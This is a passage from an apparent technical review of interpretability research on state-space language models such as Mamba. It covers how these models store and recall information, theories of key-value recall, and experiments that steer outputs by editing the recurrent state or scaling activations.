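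The reconstructions omitted numbers most often. In 256-token news texts, the 130-million-parameter model omitted 50.8% of numbers and the 1.4-billion-parameter model omitted 22.7%. The models also often omitted names of organizations, and they retained tweets in African American English less well than their equivalents in standard American English. Omitted tokens also tended to be rarer in the training data. The main text says the models omitted the earliest tokens up to six times as often as the latest, but the caption of the corresponding plot says later positions had more errors.

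Hossain and colleagues did not use decay rates, so their results don't show why a number can't be decoded. The model might never store it, a mode might lose it through decay, later writes might interfere with it, or the decoder might miss a number that is still there. Measuring retention at the same tokens would help to separate these explanations. If a number had entered modes that still retained 90% of it, decay could not account for the failure.

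Koren and colleagues studied what a state can hold when nothing fades. In their theory the decay factor is exactly 1, so the layer is a set of perfect integrators. In the key-value recall task, the short convolution brings each value together with the key before it, and the layer adds their product to the state:

$$H = \sum_{i} v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad Hq = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) .$$

A query q that equals one of the keys retrieves the matching value plus the kind of interference Chen and colleagues describe in Mamba-2.

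In a trained linear layer whose state is a sum that never fades, the raw state looked random because each number in it mixed all the stored pairs. Reading one mode at a time would therefore fail completely, but when the researchers projected the state back onto the vocabulary, a table of the pairs appeared.

The theory also predicts how often recall succeeds. For F pairs, a vocabulary of V tokens, N state components and token vectors of length D, the success rate is about

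$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right) ,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs and 1,024 tokens, this gives about 81% for N = D = 32 and over 99.9% for N = D = 64. Trained linear layers followed the curve closely. Full Mamba layers, which do have decay, followed it after the researchers adjusted one constant. These tests used synthetic tasks, and the theory leaves out selective forgetting, so it is unclear how well it describes recall in ordinary text.

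### Changing the state to change the output

The last step of the procedure requires an intervention with a predictable effect. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) shows that this is possible for the state as a whole. The researchers derived a vector from pairs of contrasting prompts and added it to the state of Mamba or RWKV-v5, which changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction. Also changing the features that pass between layers increased the effect slightly, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers did not sort the state by decay rate.

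Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, translated each layer's state into a ranking of words. They calculated how a small change to the state affects the model's final features at the current and later tokens, then averaged this over 1,000 passages to get a fixed matrix that produces the ranking. They tested this method on concepts that a model needs for an answer but that are not the answer itself.

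In Mamba-2 2.7B, these concepts were easier to read from the state than from the features passing between layers on all six kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, order of operations in arithmetic scored 0.795 from the state and 0.460 from the features, and correcting typing errors scored 0.706 and 0.303. Poetry scored only 0.101 from the state. Earlier words from a list could also be read from the state after they had become harder to read elsewhere.

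Wang and Reid could make a model name a different concept, such as Brazil instead of Canada, by editing only its state. The edits were less reliable when the answer depended on a further step. The models often produced the edited concept itself instead of the answer that followed from it.

Decay affects their matrix indirectly, because a state that lasts longer can influence more later tokens, but they did not rank modes by decay. They averaged over passages of at most 128 tokens. A mode with a time constant of 1,000 tokens has most of its influence beyond that range, so the matrix may underestimate the influence of the slowest modes.

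Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve performance rather than change a particular answer. They looked for a layer that seemed to force information through a narrow set of features, and multiplied selected activations in that layer by a constant. They report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for individual tasks. The list of test models includes a steered and a redesigned version of Mamba-130M as separate entries.

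The researchers call the selected activations delta-sensitive, after Mamba's step size Δ. But they chose these activations by how much they varied across texts and how much removing them hurt predictions, not by decay rate. In Mamba-130M, they selected 668 of 768 activation subspaces (87%) and multiplied them by 2 or 5. This is close to amplifying the whole layer, so the performance gain is weak evidence that a small set of features was the bottleneck. The redesigned model adds state updates on several time scales, but it also has six other changes, so its results don't isolate the effect of those updates.

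### The search for an accumulating mode

No published study appears to have identified a single mode in a trained state-space language model that accumulates evidence as the slow mode in the sentiment networks does. The studies that related decay factors to token importance, or step sizes to reading times, did not trace what individual modes added up. Endy and colleagues compared thirds of a layer rather than single modes, and most other work examines the state as a whole.

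The nearest case comes from synthetic data. In *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues trained small Mamba models on sequences of zeros and ones. In the simplest version, each sequence has its own fixed probabilities for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1, and the model has to estimate them as it reads. The best prediction depends only on counts. If the current symbol has occurred n times before and a 1 followed it m times, the best probability for a 1 is

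$$\frac{m+\beta}{n+2\beta} ,$$

where β describes how the probabilities vary between sequences. With β = 1, n = 8 and m = 6, this gives 0.7.

A model with one Mamba layer matched these predictions closely. It failed without the short convolution, which gives the layer each symbol together with the one before it. A simplified layer that kept the convolution but dropped the gate and the other nonlinear functions did as well as the full layer.

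An exact count gives every occurrence the same weight, so a recurrence that stores it needs a decay factor very close to 1. With λ = 0.99, the estimate would be about as noisy as one from a plain count over the last 200 symbols, however long the sequence. If a model's predictions closely matched the best prediction on much longer sequences, that would therefore be good evidence of accumulation.

Even then, the predictions would not show which mode holds which count. The task requires running totals for the four possible pairs of symbols, and Bondaschi and colleagues used Mamba-2, where the components of a head can't be distinguished by their decay. Identifying the separate totals would require tracing how each pair of symbols changes the state, then altering one total and checking that this changes only the predictions made after that pair's first symbol.
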